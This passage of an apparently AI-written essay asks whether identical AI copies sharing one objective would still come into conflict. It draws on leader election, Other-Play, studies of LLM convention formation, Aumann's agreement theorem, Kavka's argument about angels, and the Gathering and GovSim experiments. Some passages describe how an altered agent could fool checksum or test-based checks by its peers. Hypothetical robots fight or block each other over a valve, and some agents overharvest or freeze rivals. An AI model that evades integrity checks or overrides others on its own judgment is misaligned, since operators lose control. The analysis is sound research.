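Computer scientists study a general form of this problem called leader election, in which a group of identical machines must choose exactly one of its members as leader. *Leader Election*, a chapter on distributed computing, gives the argument above for machines in a ring that act in step. If one of them becomes leader, they all do, even if they know how many machines there are. The problem matters because a single leader can organise everything else. Fokkink points out in *Leader Election for Anonymous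 Networks* that a leader can go round the network and give every other machine a name.

Angluin defined the problem in 1980, and *Symmetry breaking in anonymous networks* credits her with using coverings, an idea from topology, to show when it is unsolvable. Suppose a red, a green and a blue robot stand in a ring and talk only to their neighbours. They can elect a leader by the rule that red leads. Now suppose there are six robots in the ring, coloured red, green, blue, red, green, blue. Each has neighbours of the same colours as its counterpart in the smaller ring, so the larger ring covers the smaller one. The two red robots send and receive the same messages in every round, so both become leader. Some differences between the robots are therefore not enough to elect a single leader if the pattern of differences repeats.

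Slight differences in timing often break ties between real robots, but they can't be relied on. By Fokkink's theorem, no procedure that is certain to finish can elect a leader among identical machines without unique names, even when messages take varying times to arrive, because the timing might happen to keep the machines alike.

The best-known example is the dining philosophers. Five philosophers sit at a round table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. Suppose they all follow the rule "pick up the left fork, then the right". If they start together, each picks up the left fork and waits for the right one, which a neighbour is holding, so nobody eats. If the rule adds "put your fork down after a minute and try again", they all put their forks down and pick them up again together, and still nobody eats. Lehmann and Rabin proved in *On the Advantages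 of Free Choice* (1981) that, under natural assumptions and without central control, no deterministic program shared by all the philosophers can guarantee that they avoid getting stuck. This holds even if every philosopher wants everyone to eat.

### Coins, labels and positions

Lehmann and Rabin showed that philosophers who can make random choices can escape deadlock. Each tosses a coin to decide which fork to reach for first. If the other fork isn't free, it puts down the one it has and tosses again. Eventually the coins fall differently and somebody eats. However, *On the generalized dining philosophers problem* (Herescu and Palamidessi, 2001) shows that this method can fail with some other arrangements of seats and forks if the philosophers move in an unlucky enough order. It proposes that the philosophers assign random priorities instead.

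At the door, each robot can toss a fair coin and go if it comes up heads. Exactly one goes in two of the four possible results, so the robots are still stuck after one round with probability ½, and after k rounds with probability

1/2ᵏ

This chance is less than one in a thousand after ten rounds, but it never reaches zero, so no fixed number of rounds is certain to be enough. The average wait is two rounds. The coin tosses also have to be independent. Computers usually generate "random" numbers by calculation from a starting number, so copies that start from the same number get the same tosses. If an operator fixes the random numbers to keep the robots alike, the robots can no longer use the tosses to get through the door.

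Coin flips work less well when there are many tasks to share out. If five robots each pick one of five tasks at random, the chance that they all pick different ones is 5!/5⁵, or about 4%.

| Robots and tasks | Chance that every task gets a robot | Average share of tasks that get one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% |
| 3 | 22% | 70% |
| 5 | 3.8% | 67% |
| 10 | 0.04% | 65% |

As the colony grows, a perfect division of labour soon becomes very unlikely, but the average share of work left undone rises slowly and levels off at about 37 per cent. The robots can also repair the result if any robot that is alone on a task keeps it and the rest draw again from the tasks that are left.

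Labels do better, as they did when two robots took turns with a battery. Robot 1 takes task 1, robot 2 takes task 2, and so on, which covers every task at once. The gain depends on the task. In another of Regan's examples, the payoff is 4 if exactly one of two agents pushes a button, 3 if both do and 0 if neither does. If each pushes with the same probability p, the average payoff is 8p − 5p², which peaks at 3.2 when p is 0.8. With labels, one agent pushes and the other doesn't, so the payoff is always 4.

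Somebody has to assign the labels, though, and *Symmetry breaking in anonymous networks* notes that labels can also get lost or corrupted. Copying a robot's memory also copies its serial number, so an operator who restores the whole colony from robot 1's saved state will give all hundred robots the same number. The robots could make new labels by tossing coins. If each uses the results of forty tosses as its number, the chance that any two of the hundred match is about one in 200 million.

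Identical robots can use their positions instead of labels to choose a leader. In a network of tunnels shaped like a star, the robot at the centre can lead because no other robot has a similar position. In a single straight tunnel, the robots can count off from the left if they agree which end is left, but otherwise the two end robots may be in the same situation. Dereniowski and Pelc (2012), in *Leader Election for Anonymous Asynchronous Agents in Arbitrary Networks*, considered identical agents that move around a network with unmarked junctions. These agents can elect a leader only by using differences in their starting positions, which they have to discover by exploring and meeting one another.

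### Codes that only partners understand

Agents can also settle such questions during training by learning a convention, which is a way of acting that works because everyone follows it. Copies of one trained agent share the same conventions, but agents from separate training runs may not.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. A match on any of nine levers is worth 1 point, and a match on the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents that train together learn to pull the same one of the nine and score 1 every time. But chance determines which one they learn, so agents from separate training runs usually pull different levers and score nothing. Two agents that haven't trained together and pick among the nine at random would average only 0.11. They would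 do much better by pulling the tenth lever, because it is the only one that stands out. Team reasoning in its simplest form doesn't determine which lever to pull, because nine combinations tie for best.

Their main experiment used Hanabi, a cooperative card game. The players lay out cards of five colours in numerical order, scoring a point for each, up to 25. They see each other's cards but not their own, so they depend on hints, which are limited in number and may name only a colour or a number. Agents that train together turn these hints into a code. One agent gave a certain colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but a partner from another training run took it to mean "play your second card".

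To prevent such private codes, Other-Play changes what the agents practise. In ordinary self-play, training looks for the strategies π₁ and π₂ with the highest score J(π₁, π₂). Other-Play instead maximises the average of

J(π₁, φ(π₂))

where φ is a random relabelling that makes no difference to the game, such as swapping red and blue. A code that depends on a particular colour now fails in training, because the partner may see that colour as another.

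| Training method | Score with the training partner | Score with partners from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play plus Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play plus a card-prediction exercise | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| All three | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Scores fell from 23.97 to 2.52 even though all these agents wanted the same thing and had learned by the same method. The fall overstates the effect of separate training runs, because the twelve agents in each group also had four different network designs. Hu and colleagues report that another self-play agent lost about 3 points when its partners differed from it only in the random numbers used in training. Agents that avoid private codes also play better with people. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 with the best Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent.

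Other-Play has to be told which relabellings make no difference, and in Hanabi there are 120 ways of rearranging the colours. *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) built this symmetry into the agents, and could also apply it to agents that were already trained. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) avoided the need for a list of relabellings by training a series of agents, each learning to play with the one at the level below. An earlier attempt at this had failed, but training all the levels at once gave competitive results. In *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025), agents learned the symmetries, including some that go beyond relabelling.

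This remedy is for agents that aren't copies. A colony of robots that all run on a single set of weights can use private codes without trouble. The danger comes when the operator replaces half the robots with ones from a new training run, whose signals look the same but mean something else.

### Language models that settle on a convention

Copies of a language model can also form conventions after training by interacting with each other. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly paired 24 agents at random and had each choose one of ten letters. Both agents gained points if their letters matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent could remember only its last five meetings, and nobody told it that it belonged to a larger group. The whole group still settled on one letter by about the fifteenth round with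 three of the four models, and somewhat later with the oldest, Llama 2. Groups of up to 200 also reached agreement.

A version with only two letters shows how copies might have failed to coordinate. After one meeting, agents that had matched their partner kept their letter 99.4 per cent of the time, and agents that had not matched switched 97.3 per cent of the time. Switching makes sense if the partner keeps its letter. But if two mismatched agents met again, both would usually switch, so they would match only about 5 per cent of the time. Random pairing helps because each agent's next partner has a different history.

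The winning letter depended partly on a bias the agents shared. In the two-letter version, they showed no preference on their first move, but by their third they were treating mirror-image histories differently. An agent chose M 85 per cent of the time after one history, but chose Q only 45 per cent of the time after the same history with the letters swapped. Because every agent had the same slight bias toward M, the effect added up across the group. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) found that early luck often decides the outcome in small groups, but that beyond a certain size every run ends with the same word. A shared bias like this helps copies agree, but it doesn't help them agree on something good, so in Hi-Lo it could lead them to Low as easily as to High.

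Once a convention was in place, the agents kept to it. Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the other letter. When there were enough of these, the whole group switched to their letter, though it took more of them to replace a letter that the model favoured. An operator could use a few such robots to change a colony's bad convention, but a few faulty robots could also make a colony abandon a good one.

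De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, asked how large a group of copies can be and still agree. They gave each agent one of two meaningless opinions at random. Then they picked agents one at a time, showed each a list of everyone else's current opinions, and asked it to choose again. Let m be the majority's lead as a fraction of the group, so that m is 0.2 when the group is split 60 to 40. For nearly all the models, the chance that an agent chose the majority opinion was close to

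P = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

where tanh is a standard S-shaped function and β, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly the agent follows the crowd. If β is 1 and the split is 60 to 40, an agent joins the majority about 60 per cent of the time, which leaves things as they are. If β is 3, it does so 77 per cent of the time, and the majority grows.

For most models, β fell as the group grew. Full agreement needs β to be above about half the natural logarithm of the number of agents, which is 1.7 for 30 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. De Marzo and colleagues estimated that the largest group that could fully agree was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested. These models are old, and the limit generally rose with a model's score on a test of general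 knowledge and reasoning, so current models may well be able to agree in larger groups.

The reason for the limit is less clear. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) argues that the limit is one of perception, because agents recognise a large majority in a group of any size but have more trouble detecting a small one as the group grows. De Marzo and colleagues had found no major decline in simple counting as lists got longer, which seems to be evidence against this explanation. But noticing a slight lead while choosing an opinion may be harder than counting on request. The reanalysis also gives Llama 3 70B a limit of about 50, perhaps because it only requires β to be above 1.

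*Science Advances* published the study in 2026. The news report *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) quotes De Marzo as saying that the results show "a basic ingredient is in place", not that agents can work together on complex tasks. The experiment involved no rewards and no division of labour, and following the crowd makes dividing labour harder. For example, if two tunnels hold equal amounts of ore and 60 per cent of the robots are already in one, robots with a β of 3 will mostly join the crowded tunnel.

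### When waste turns into conflict

In one of De Marzo and colleagues' simulations, a group of 150 agents broke into smaller and smaller groups until each group could agree. This happened because the researchers had set a rule that any group that failed to agree would split, not because the agents quarreled.

The starving philosophers aren't in conflict either, although each is holding a fork that its neighbour needs. None of them is trying to keep the neighbour hungry, and each would welcome an end to the deadlock. Two robots that collide in a doorway aren't in conflict either, because they damage each other only by accident. As long as they share an objective and know the same things, one can push the other back through the door to clear the way, and the other won't resist. Coordination among such robots can therefore fail very badly and still cause only waste.

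A coordination problem can lead to conflict if the robots care which solution they get. Suppose A and B must both keep left or both keep right in a tunnel, and neither makes any deliveries if they differ. Keeping left gives A 6 deliveries a day and B 4, because it suits A's route. Keeping right gives A 4 and B 6. If both want the highest total, they have no reason to disagree, because either rule gives 10. But if each wants its own deliveries, A may keep left in the hope that B will give in. A loses the 4 deliveries a day it could have had by giving in, but if B gives in first, A gains 2 a day from then on. B can reason the same way. If both hold out for a week, they block the tunnel on purpose and each loses 28 deliveries.

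*Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) tested language models in a milder version of this position. Agents on a network chose between red and blue, with preferences split evenly between the two. The open-source models mostly failed to agree unless communication was global. For most of them, the largest group of agreeing agents was smaller with only local communication than with none. Llama 3 8B was one of the exceptions, apparently because it favoured red anyway.

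Conflict can also arise if a convention becomes an end in itself. A robot trained to deliver ore will stop keeping left when this no longer works, but a robot trained to keep left will continue. If half the colony has learned to keep left and half to keep right, their aims conflict, even though someone chose both rules to help with deliveries. A robot that is stuck looks the same from the other side of the door as one that refuses to give way.

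## Check what happens when the agents know different things

Robots that all want the same outcome can still oppose each other on purpose if they disagree about how to get it. For example, suppose robots A and B both want the colony to make as many deliveries as possible, and both reach the valve on a coolant pipe. The colony makes 10 deliveries that day if the valve is in the right position and none if it is in the wrong one. Before the robots look at their sensors, "open" and "closed" are equally likely to be right. A's sensor, which is right 80 per cent of the time, reads "open". B's sensor, which is right 70 per cent of the time, reads "closed". Their errors are independent.

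If each robot relies on its own sensor, A expects 8 deliveries if the valve is open and 2 if it is closed, while B expects 3 and 7. B therefore thinks that A's opening the valve would lose the colony 4 deliveries, so it has good reason to hold the handle shut. B even has reason to break A's arm if the repairs would mean only 3 fewer deliveries. A has more reason still to fight, because it thinks that B's keeping the valve closed would lose the colony 6 deliveries. A common payoff makes theft and threats pointless only among robots that agree on how many deliveries each action would produce.

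They would agree if they put their evidence together. By Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, each reading multiplies the odds. A's reading favours "open" by 4 to 1 and B's favours "closed" by 7 to 3, so the odds on "open" are

(4/1) × (3/7) = 12/7

or about 63 per cent. An open valve is then worth 6.3 deliveries and a closed one 3.7, so B should let go of the handle.

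B may not need a message. If B sees A reach out to open the valve, and knows that A runs the same program and has an 80 per cent sensor, it can work out what A's sensor read, because B would only open the valve after that reading. B could not infer this as reliably from a stranger's action, since a stranger might want something else or weigh evidence differently. The advantage of running the same program shrinks as the robots' memories grow, because A might then have many other reasons for reaching out.

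So the two robots fight over the valve only if something stops them from pooling what they know. To pool it, they have to start from the same odds and weigh evidence in the same way. Their reports have to be honest, and each has to understand the other's. They also need time to exchange reports and some assurance that the other is still an unaltered copy. In most cases, a common payoff removes the motive to lie. Own-share robots gain by bluffing about their strength, as Fearon's states did, but A gains nothing by misleading B about the valve. A would have a reason to exaggerate only if it thought B would give its report too little weight.

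### Why copies should not agree to disagree

In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors must be equal, even if the two have different information. A prior is the probability someone gives an event before getting any private information, and a posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. Common knowledge, as in team reasoning, means that each person knows both posteriors, knows that the other knows them, and so on.

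To prove this, let q₁ be A's posterior and q₂ be B's. Let P be the set of situations that the two robots' common knowledge leaves open. It contains the situations A can't rule out, the ones B couldn't rule out if any of those were the real one, and so on.

1. A's information divides P into separate groups of situations, according to what A would have seen. Since A's posterior is common knowledge, it is q₁ in every group.
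2. A probability that is q₁ in every group is also q₁ over P as a whole.
3. B's information divides P into different groups, and the same reasoning gives q₂ over P as a whole.
4. With one prior, the event has only one probability over P, so q₁ = q₂.

Two robots can know each other's figures and still disagree. Aumann gave an example with four equally likely states, adapted here to a tunnel whose roof is sound only in states 1 and 4. A can tell only whether the state is one of the first two or one of the last two, and B can tell only whether it is state 4. In state 1, A puts the chance of a sound roof at one half and B puts it at one third, and each can work out the other's figure. But as far as B knows, the state could be 3, in which case A would not know whether B's figure was one third or 1. The figures are therefore not common knowledge, and the robots can go on disagreeing.

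If B now announces its figure, A learns nothing new, but the announcement publicly rules out state 4. If A then repeats "one half", B learns that the state isn't 3, because in state 3 A would now be certain that the roof was unsound. B then changes its figure to one half, and they agree. An announcement can help settle a dispute even if the listener already knew what it would be.

Sharing only probabilities also works poorly, because a probability doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. Aumann illustrated this with coin tosses, and the same applies to test drilling. Suppose robots A and B want to know how likely the next hole in a seam is to strike ore, and at the start they consider every success rate equally likely. A drills once and strikes ore, so it estimates two thirds. B drills four times and strikes ore once, so it estimates one third. Averaging their estimates would give 50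 per cent, but two strikes in five holes give three sevenths, or about 43 per cent. According to Aumann's result, the robots would reach agreement if they kept exchanging revised estimates, but they would agree sooner if they shared how many holes they had drilled and how many had struck ore.

The economist John Harsanyi argued that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. In a paper quoted by Econlib, Cowen and Hanson describe a common prior as the assumption that two people would believe the same thing given the same information. Aumann granted that people who respect each other often disagree heartily, even after long discussion, but thought this might be because each suspects the other of a systematic bias in reasoning.

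That nearly describes two copies of a program, which also share their biases. Aumann's theorem therefore fits copies better than it fits any two people, and it is one of the best arguments for the harmony claim.

However, language models don't follow Bayes's rule exactly. Two copies given the same facts in different orders may still disagree, though an operator can make this less likely by putting the facts in a standard order and averaging several answers.

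Pooling can go wrong in a large colony if robots pass on reports without saying where they came from. If A tells two other robots that its sensor read "open", and all three then tell B, B may count three readings instead of one. It would then put the chance of "open" at 96 per cent instead of 63. In this way, two halves of a colony could become nearly certain of opposite things, each from a single reading.

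### When there is no time to talk

Even honest copies may not be able to exchange everything they know. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) gives the example of two robots pushing a box. Talking takes time they could spend pushing, so they may do better to talk only occasionally. In between, each has to act on its own sensor readings.

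Economists call a group whose members share one payoff but have different information a team. The theory of teams, developed by Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner, asks what rule each member should follow and which messages are worth sending. In the valve example, if each robot acts on its own reading and the valve jams whenever they pull in opposite directions, the colony gets its 10 deliveries only when both sensors are right. This happens 56 per cent of the time, for an average of 5.6. If B leaves the valve to A, the average is 8. Talking couldn't improve on that, because the robots should follow A's better sensor whenever they disagree. A good rule can therefore replace communication here, provided the robots know in advance whose sensor is better.

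Messages become useful when a third robot, C, arrives with another 70 per cent sensor. If B and C both read "closed" and A reads "open", the pooled evidence favours "closed" by 58 per cent to 42, and this time A should yield. Following the pooled evidence raises the average to 8.26 deliveries, so asking B and C is worthwhile if it reduces that average by less than about a quarter of a delivery.

Finding the best rules is much harder when the robots act over many steps. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) describes the standard model, in which all the agents receive the same reward and each one's actions affect all the others, but each must choose using only local information. An agent's plan has to specify what it will do after every possible sequence of observations. With two possible observations at each of ten steps, there are 2,046 such sequences.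 If the robot also has two possible actions each time, the number of different plans has 616 digits.

A robot working alone has just as many plans, but it can simplify planning by summing up everything it has seen as one set of probabilities at each step and planning from there. Two robots with separate observations have different summaries, and each has to allow for everything the other might have seen and what the other would do as a result.

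Bernstein and colleagues proved that this difference is fundamental. When one agent can see everything, the time needed to find the best plan grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. No method can achieve this for two or more agents with separate observations. Their problem is NEXP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems whose answers a computer could check in exponential time if given the right guess. Solving it probably takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, which grows like 2 to the power 2ⁿ. That number is already more than 4 billion when n is 5. With three or more agents, the problem is just as hard even if their combined observations would reveal everything.

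Making the agents identical doesn't make the problem easier. Bernstein and colleagues based their proof on a puzzle about covering a huge grid with patterned tiles so that neighbouring tiles always match. Each of two agents sees one square of the grid, chosen at random, and names a tile for it. They lose a point if they name different tiles for the same square, or tiles that don't match for neighbouring squares. To be sure of never losing a point, both must follow the same complete tiling. The perfect solution is therefore two identical agents, and the hard part is finding the tiling they should share.

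This result is about the worst case, but an operator can often find a good enough plan in advance and install it in every robot. A plan that isn't the best leads to conflict only if the robots go against it on their own judgement.

### Making sure the other robot is still a copy

B gives way at the valve because it trusts A's report. But a fault or an intruder may have altered A since the morning. How much doubt B can tolerate depends on what kind of alteration it suspects. Let f be the chance that A now reports "open" whatever its sensor reads. B should then yield only if

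(0.8 + 0.2f) / (0.2 + 0.8f) > 7/3

where the left side is how strongly A's report now favours "open", and the right side is how strongly B's own reading favours "closed". This holds if f is below one fifth. The same method gives the other limits in the table.

| What may have happened to A | B should yield if the chance is below |
|---|---|
| Its sensor has failed and reads at random | 1 in 3 |
| It reports "open" whatever its sensor reads | 1 in 5 |
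| A saboteur has made it find out the right position and report the wrong one | 1 in 8 |

If B thinks there is a 15 per cent chance of sabotage, it should keep its twin from opening the valve, even though the twin is in fact loyal and probably right. The two robots fight even though they have the same objective and neither has made a mistake in reasoning.

B should also doubt its own sensor. If both sensors have the same chance f of having failed, A's overall reliability is 0.8 − 0.3f and B's is 0.7 − 0.2f. A's is higher unless failure is certain, so a B that doubts both sensors equally always yields to a report from A. To justify fighting over a possible sensor failure, B needs some reason to think its own sensor is less likely to have failed than A's. Feeling sure is not enough, because B might feel just as sure if its sensor had failed.

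To check whether A's program has been altered, B needs a measurement that A doesn't control, such as one from a sealed chip that the operator has fitted to read A's program and sign the result. A could instead send B a checksum, a short number calculated from A's whole program that would almost certainly change if the program did, but an altered A could store the original checksum and send that. B could also set A a new problem and compare A's answer with its own, but an altered A might keep a copy of the original program for answering such tests.

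Even a perfect check of the program doesn't show that A's sensor works, or that A's memory hasn't changed its aim. The operator can deal with some of this by having robots send raw sensor data, so that B relies less on A's conclusions.

### One goal, many jobs

A colony also has to divide its goal into jobs. In *Peacekeeping Conditions for an Artificial Intelligence Society*, Yamakawa (2019) argued that this division alone can bring agents with a common goal into conflict. The paper is a thought experiment about intelligent agents that people have sent to make another planet habitable, and that can build more agents. All of them share the goal, and Yamakawa assumes that none of them pretends, lies or betrays.

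The agents work far apart and have to react quickly, so each works out its own sub-goals to suit its body, task and surroundings. An agent that changed its sub-goals too often would get nothing done, so it also has reason to keep them stable. It has reason to protect its hardware too, because a machine that keeps breaking down is of little use. Its software matters less, since the others can store and restart it easily. So agents that began with one goal develop different local values and compete for resources to serve those values.

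In the mine, one robot might run the pump and another the drill, on a day when there is power for only one of them. Drilling adds 6 deliveries. If the pump stops, the mine may flood, which would lose 20 deliveries. To maximize total deliveries, the pump should get the power only if the chance of a flood is above 30 per cent. A pump robot that kept checking its job against the total would give up the power on a dry day, but one that had settled on "keep the pump running" as its goal would not. For the drill robot, this is the same as dealing with a robot that had a different objective from the start.

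Yamakawa names three obstacles to keeping sub-goals aligned. Communication may fail or arrive late. Agents may understand the same goal differently because their bodies and experience differ. Checking every sub-goal against those of every other agent also takes a lot of computing. If each of a hundred robots has ten sub-goals, there are 495,000 pairs to check between robots, and the sub-goals change throughout the day.

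Yamakawa expects similar agents to group together, because agents with the same design and circumstances can reasonably guess that they have the same goals. These groups have few internal conflicts and divide work efficiently. But the same similarity makes rivalry between groups more likely, because members may favour each other and ignore or block agents from other groups. The groups then put their effort into attack and defence instead of the planet. Guessing an agent's goals from its design is also least reliable for altered copies, because they look like all the others.

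Yamakawa's remedy is a distributed goal management system, in which agents keep adjusting their local values to one another's through dialogue. When two agents clash, a third judges which of their sub-goals contributes more to the common goal, and both have to comply with the decision. Agents also monitor one another for sub-goals that no longer fit. In an emergency, they can suspend an action or temporarily shut an agent down. Yamakawa considers the system successful if every agent can believe that all the others are pursuing acceptable goals.

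Nobody has built this system, and Yamakawa admits that it has many technical problems. The third agent faces the same obstacles as the two it judges, since it also has to receive their goals, understand them and do the calculation. But identical robots could use a new copy of their program as a particularly good judge. An operator could give it both robots' records and ask it what to do. Its answer would be close to what either robot would have concluded with all the evidence, so neither would have much reason to reject it.

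This might also help with a problem that Yamakawa's second obstacle raises in a sharper form. *Do agents with (mutually known) identical utility functions but irreconcilable knowledge sometimes fight?*, a question on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical community whose members have merged all their aims into one. The members specialise and eventually can't follow each other's expertise. They even disagree about where one field ends and another begins, as when a decision theorist claims to know something about the future of AI and machine learning researchers don't listen. Each side knows that more talk won't settle the matter and may be tempted to impose its own way. The questioner asks whether their disputes would differ at all from disputes between agents with different values.

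If the pump robot and the drill robot share an objective but can't follow each other's reasoning, both gain from an experiment that shows who is right, whereas robots with opposed aims may prefer not to find out. Copies can also learn each other's specialism by reading each other's records, much faster than a person can train for a second career. But this takes time and undoes some of the benefit of specialising.

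### Whether angels would need a government

*The Federalist 51*, probably also by Madison, contains the line "If men were angels, no government would be necessary." Kavka (1995) disagreed in *Why Even Morally Perfect People Would Need Government*. He defined a government roughly as a body that claims the sole right to use force and can enforce that claim. He argued that morally perfect people would need one because they could be honest and fair-minded and still reach different conclusions about what justice requires.

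Kavka saw several sources of such disputes. People may rank values differently, or agree on a principle but not on its scope or how it applies to a case. They may weigh complex evidence differently. Their motives may also bias them, even if their beliefs fit all the evidence they have, because motives affect which evidence they collect.

Kavka argued that angels won't always compromise, because some of them will care more about another value than about agreement. He called those who settle only on their own terms uncompromisers. They get their way against compromisers. Kavka assumed that people tend to adopt whatever disposition works, so uncompromisers would spread until the whole society was stuck in disputes. The logic is much like that of defecting in the rubble game. He thought a government could break the deadlock, because people would give way under threat of punishment and could count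 on others to keep to a settlement.

Brennan and Freiman, in *Why not anarchism?*, reply that Kavka's angels don't behave like angels. They argue that good people would notice if they were behaving badly enough to make others want a state, and would stop. They also point to ways of settling honest disagreements without a state. A baseball player and a team that can't agree on a salary go to private arbitrators. Someone who wants to nap next door to a noisy workshop can pay the neighbour to take up painting instead. If uncompromisers did exist, they would be the most eager to take control of the state. Brennan and Freiman also hold that coercion is wrong unless someone can justify it, so if neither side can show that its arrangement would work better, the society should do without a state.

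Kavka anticipated the point about arbitration. Angels who rank some other value above keeping promises will refuse to be bound, or will break their word when that value is at stake. Anyone who forces them to accept the decision is in effect a government. The baseball example doesn't avoid this problem, because the player and the team operate under a state that enforces contracts.

*Is Democratic Authority Utopophobic?*, a Bleeding Heart Libertarians blog post on the same dispute, replies that morally perfect people would normally recognise each other as perfect, and so would know enough to settle blameless disagreements peacefully. It makes an exception for bizarre cases, such as a villain with magical powers who makes 95 per cent of people believe that everyone else is a murderer. Such a case is less bizarre for software copies, because one false report in a shared log that an intruder has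 altered most of the colony could mislead a hundred loyal robots about each other at once.

Identical agents would be free of some of Kavka's disputes but not all of them.

| Source of dispute | Among copies with one shared-outcome objective |
|---|---|
| They rank values differently | Gone, if their instructions match too |
| They disagree about what a principle means or covers | Mostly gone, because copies tend to read the same words alike |
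| They judge a case differently on complex evidence | Survives, because each has its own cameras and memory |
| Their motives affect what evidence they collect | Survives if they have different jobs |
| Some of them refuse to compromise | Depends on the program, and on whether some have drifted |

The fourth row describes the pump robot, which checks the water level every hour but rarely checks the ore. Even if everything it believes is correct, it will overrate the pump if it forgets how one-sided its evidence is. The last row concerns Kavka's uncompromisers, who spread because people imitate success. Copies don't automatically imitate success, but if a developer retrained the shared weights on whatever got robots their way in disputes, every robot would become an uncompromiser at the same time.

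The remaining disputes, then, are generally about facts. Evidence can settle these, so copies need a judge much less often than Kavka's angels do. But B, at the valve with thirty seconds left and no word from A, is still 70 per cent sure that A is about to ruin the day's work. Gaus (2016) argued that a society whose members always acted on their own pure judgements about justice could never achieve justice, and that they must be prepared to depart from those judgements. B faces a small version of this problem, and does best by following a rule that leaves the valve to A, even on a day when B concludes from its own reading that it shouldn't.

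The debate about angels also suggests caution about using imagined societies to support the harmony claim. *Skepticism about unconstrained utopianism* (Hall, 2016) compares two imaginary societies of morally perfect people. G. A. Cohen's campers hold their pots, fishing rods and canoes in common, while Brennan's villagers own property and trade. Both groups live happily, so we can't tell from moral perfection alone which arrangement is right. Hall calls such stories existence proofs, which show that a set of principles would suit some possible world but reveal little about how to live in general. Likewise, a story about a hundred robots at peace is good evidence that such a colony is possible, but weak evidence about any colony someone has actually built.

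Yamakawa's colony has something close to what Kavka said angels would need. Its agents must obey a judge, and others can shut them down. Brennan and Freiman's objection to coercion has less force here, unless robots have some moral claim to be left alone. An operator could fit the valve with a lock that only the judge can open. B would then be unable to act on its sensor's reading, however sure it was that the sensor was right.

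## Test copies of one model in controlled games

We can give imaginary robots whatever motives an argument needs, but real copies of a model already have habits from their training. Researchers can study these habits by having copies play games with known payoffs. A fair test of the harmony claim needs five things:

- **The same model and instructions.** Otherwise a clash might come from a difference that the claim never covered.
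- **Shared and individual payoffs.** Some groups should play for one common score and others for separate scores, with nothing else changed.
- **Several levels of scarcity.** Two robots with a battery each behave alike whether they want a high total or only their own share.
- **A control for what the players know.** Some copies should hear that the others are copies and some should not, because being told may change behaviour by itself.
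- **A way to do harm.** Peace means little in a game where nobody could have attacked.

The most important comparison is between copies with separate scores and copies with a common score, because only the second group can be used to test whether shared ends bring peace. If copies with separate scores fight, someone who believes shared ends bring peace can answer that these copies had different ends. If they get along, the reason may be that they were trained to be polite, and that politeness might fail when the stakes rise.

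### Apples and wolves

Early support for the objection came from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo and colleagues (2017) had two agents learn by trial and error to collect apples in a game called Gathering. Each agent could also fire a beam that temporarily removed the other from the game. A hit earned no reward, according to a DeepMind blog post (2017).

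An agent can still gain by hitting its rival when apples are scarce. Suppose each agent can pick 6 apples a minute. If 20 apples appear every minute, each picks 6, and any time spent aiming is wasted. If only 6 appear, the agents get 3 each, but one that removes its rival for a minute can pick all 6. Firing is then worthwhile if aiming takes less time than picking 3 apples.

The agents learned to behave much like this. Hess reports in *Smarter Robots Are More Likely to Stab Each Other in the Back*, a news article on the study, that they froze each other more often when the researchers reduced the supply of apples and left each other alone when apples were plentiful. Agents with larger neural networks fired more often regardless of the supply. This may be partly because larger networks were better able to learn to hit a rival, which Leibo and colleagues noted takes more coordination than leaving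 it alone.

In their second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chased a prey. When one caught it, each wolf within a certain distance got a reward, which was higher if both were there. Larger networks, and so greater ability, made the agents more cooperative in this game, though they had made them more aggressive in the first.

Comparing Gathering with Wolfpack is not a fair test of individual against shared payoffs, because the wolves' payoffs could differ. A wolf that was too far away got nothing. Leibo and colleagues found that, depending on the settings, Wolfpack could have the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma or of Chicken. The two games also differed in many other ways.

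The agents also weren't copies of one another. Each trained its own network, so they had the same learning method and kind of objective but different weights. Gathering is good evidence that scarcity can turn agents against each other when each is trained to maximize its own share, but it doesn't show what identical agents would do.

### Five copies and one lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on a similar problem. Its simulation, GovSim, gives a group of agents a resource that grows back unless they take too much. Depending on the version, the agents fish in a lake, graze sheep on a common pasture, or run factories that pollute. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the work and describes groups of five agents, each running a separate instance of the same model. Each agent aims to survive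 and to consume as much as it can.

The lake starts with 100 tons of fish. Whatever the agents leave doubles by the next month, up to a limit of 100 tons. If each of the five agents takes 10 tons, the remaining 50 tons grow back to 100, and they can do the same every month. If each takes 12, the stock falls to 80 tons after a month and 40 after two, and in the third month they empty the lake. If each takes 20, they empty it at once. By taking 10 tons a month, each agent catches 120 tons in a year, so even a selfish agent should prefer this to a single catch of 20, as long as the others hold back too.

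Most of the models in the 2024 study took far too much, often using up the resource in the first month, and even the best sustained it in at most 54 per cent of runs. The agents deprived each other of fish, but they may have done so because they misjudged how fast the stock would recover, which would make this a shared mistake rather than a conflict.

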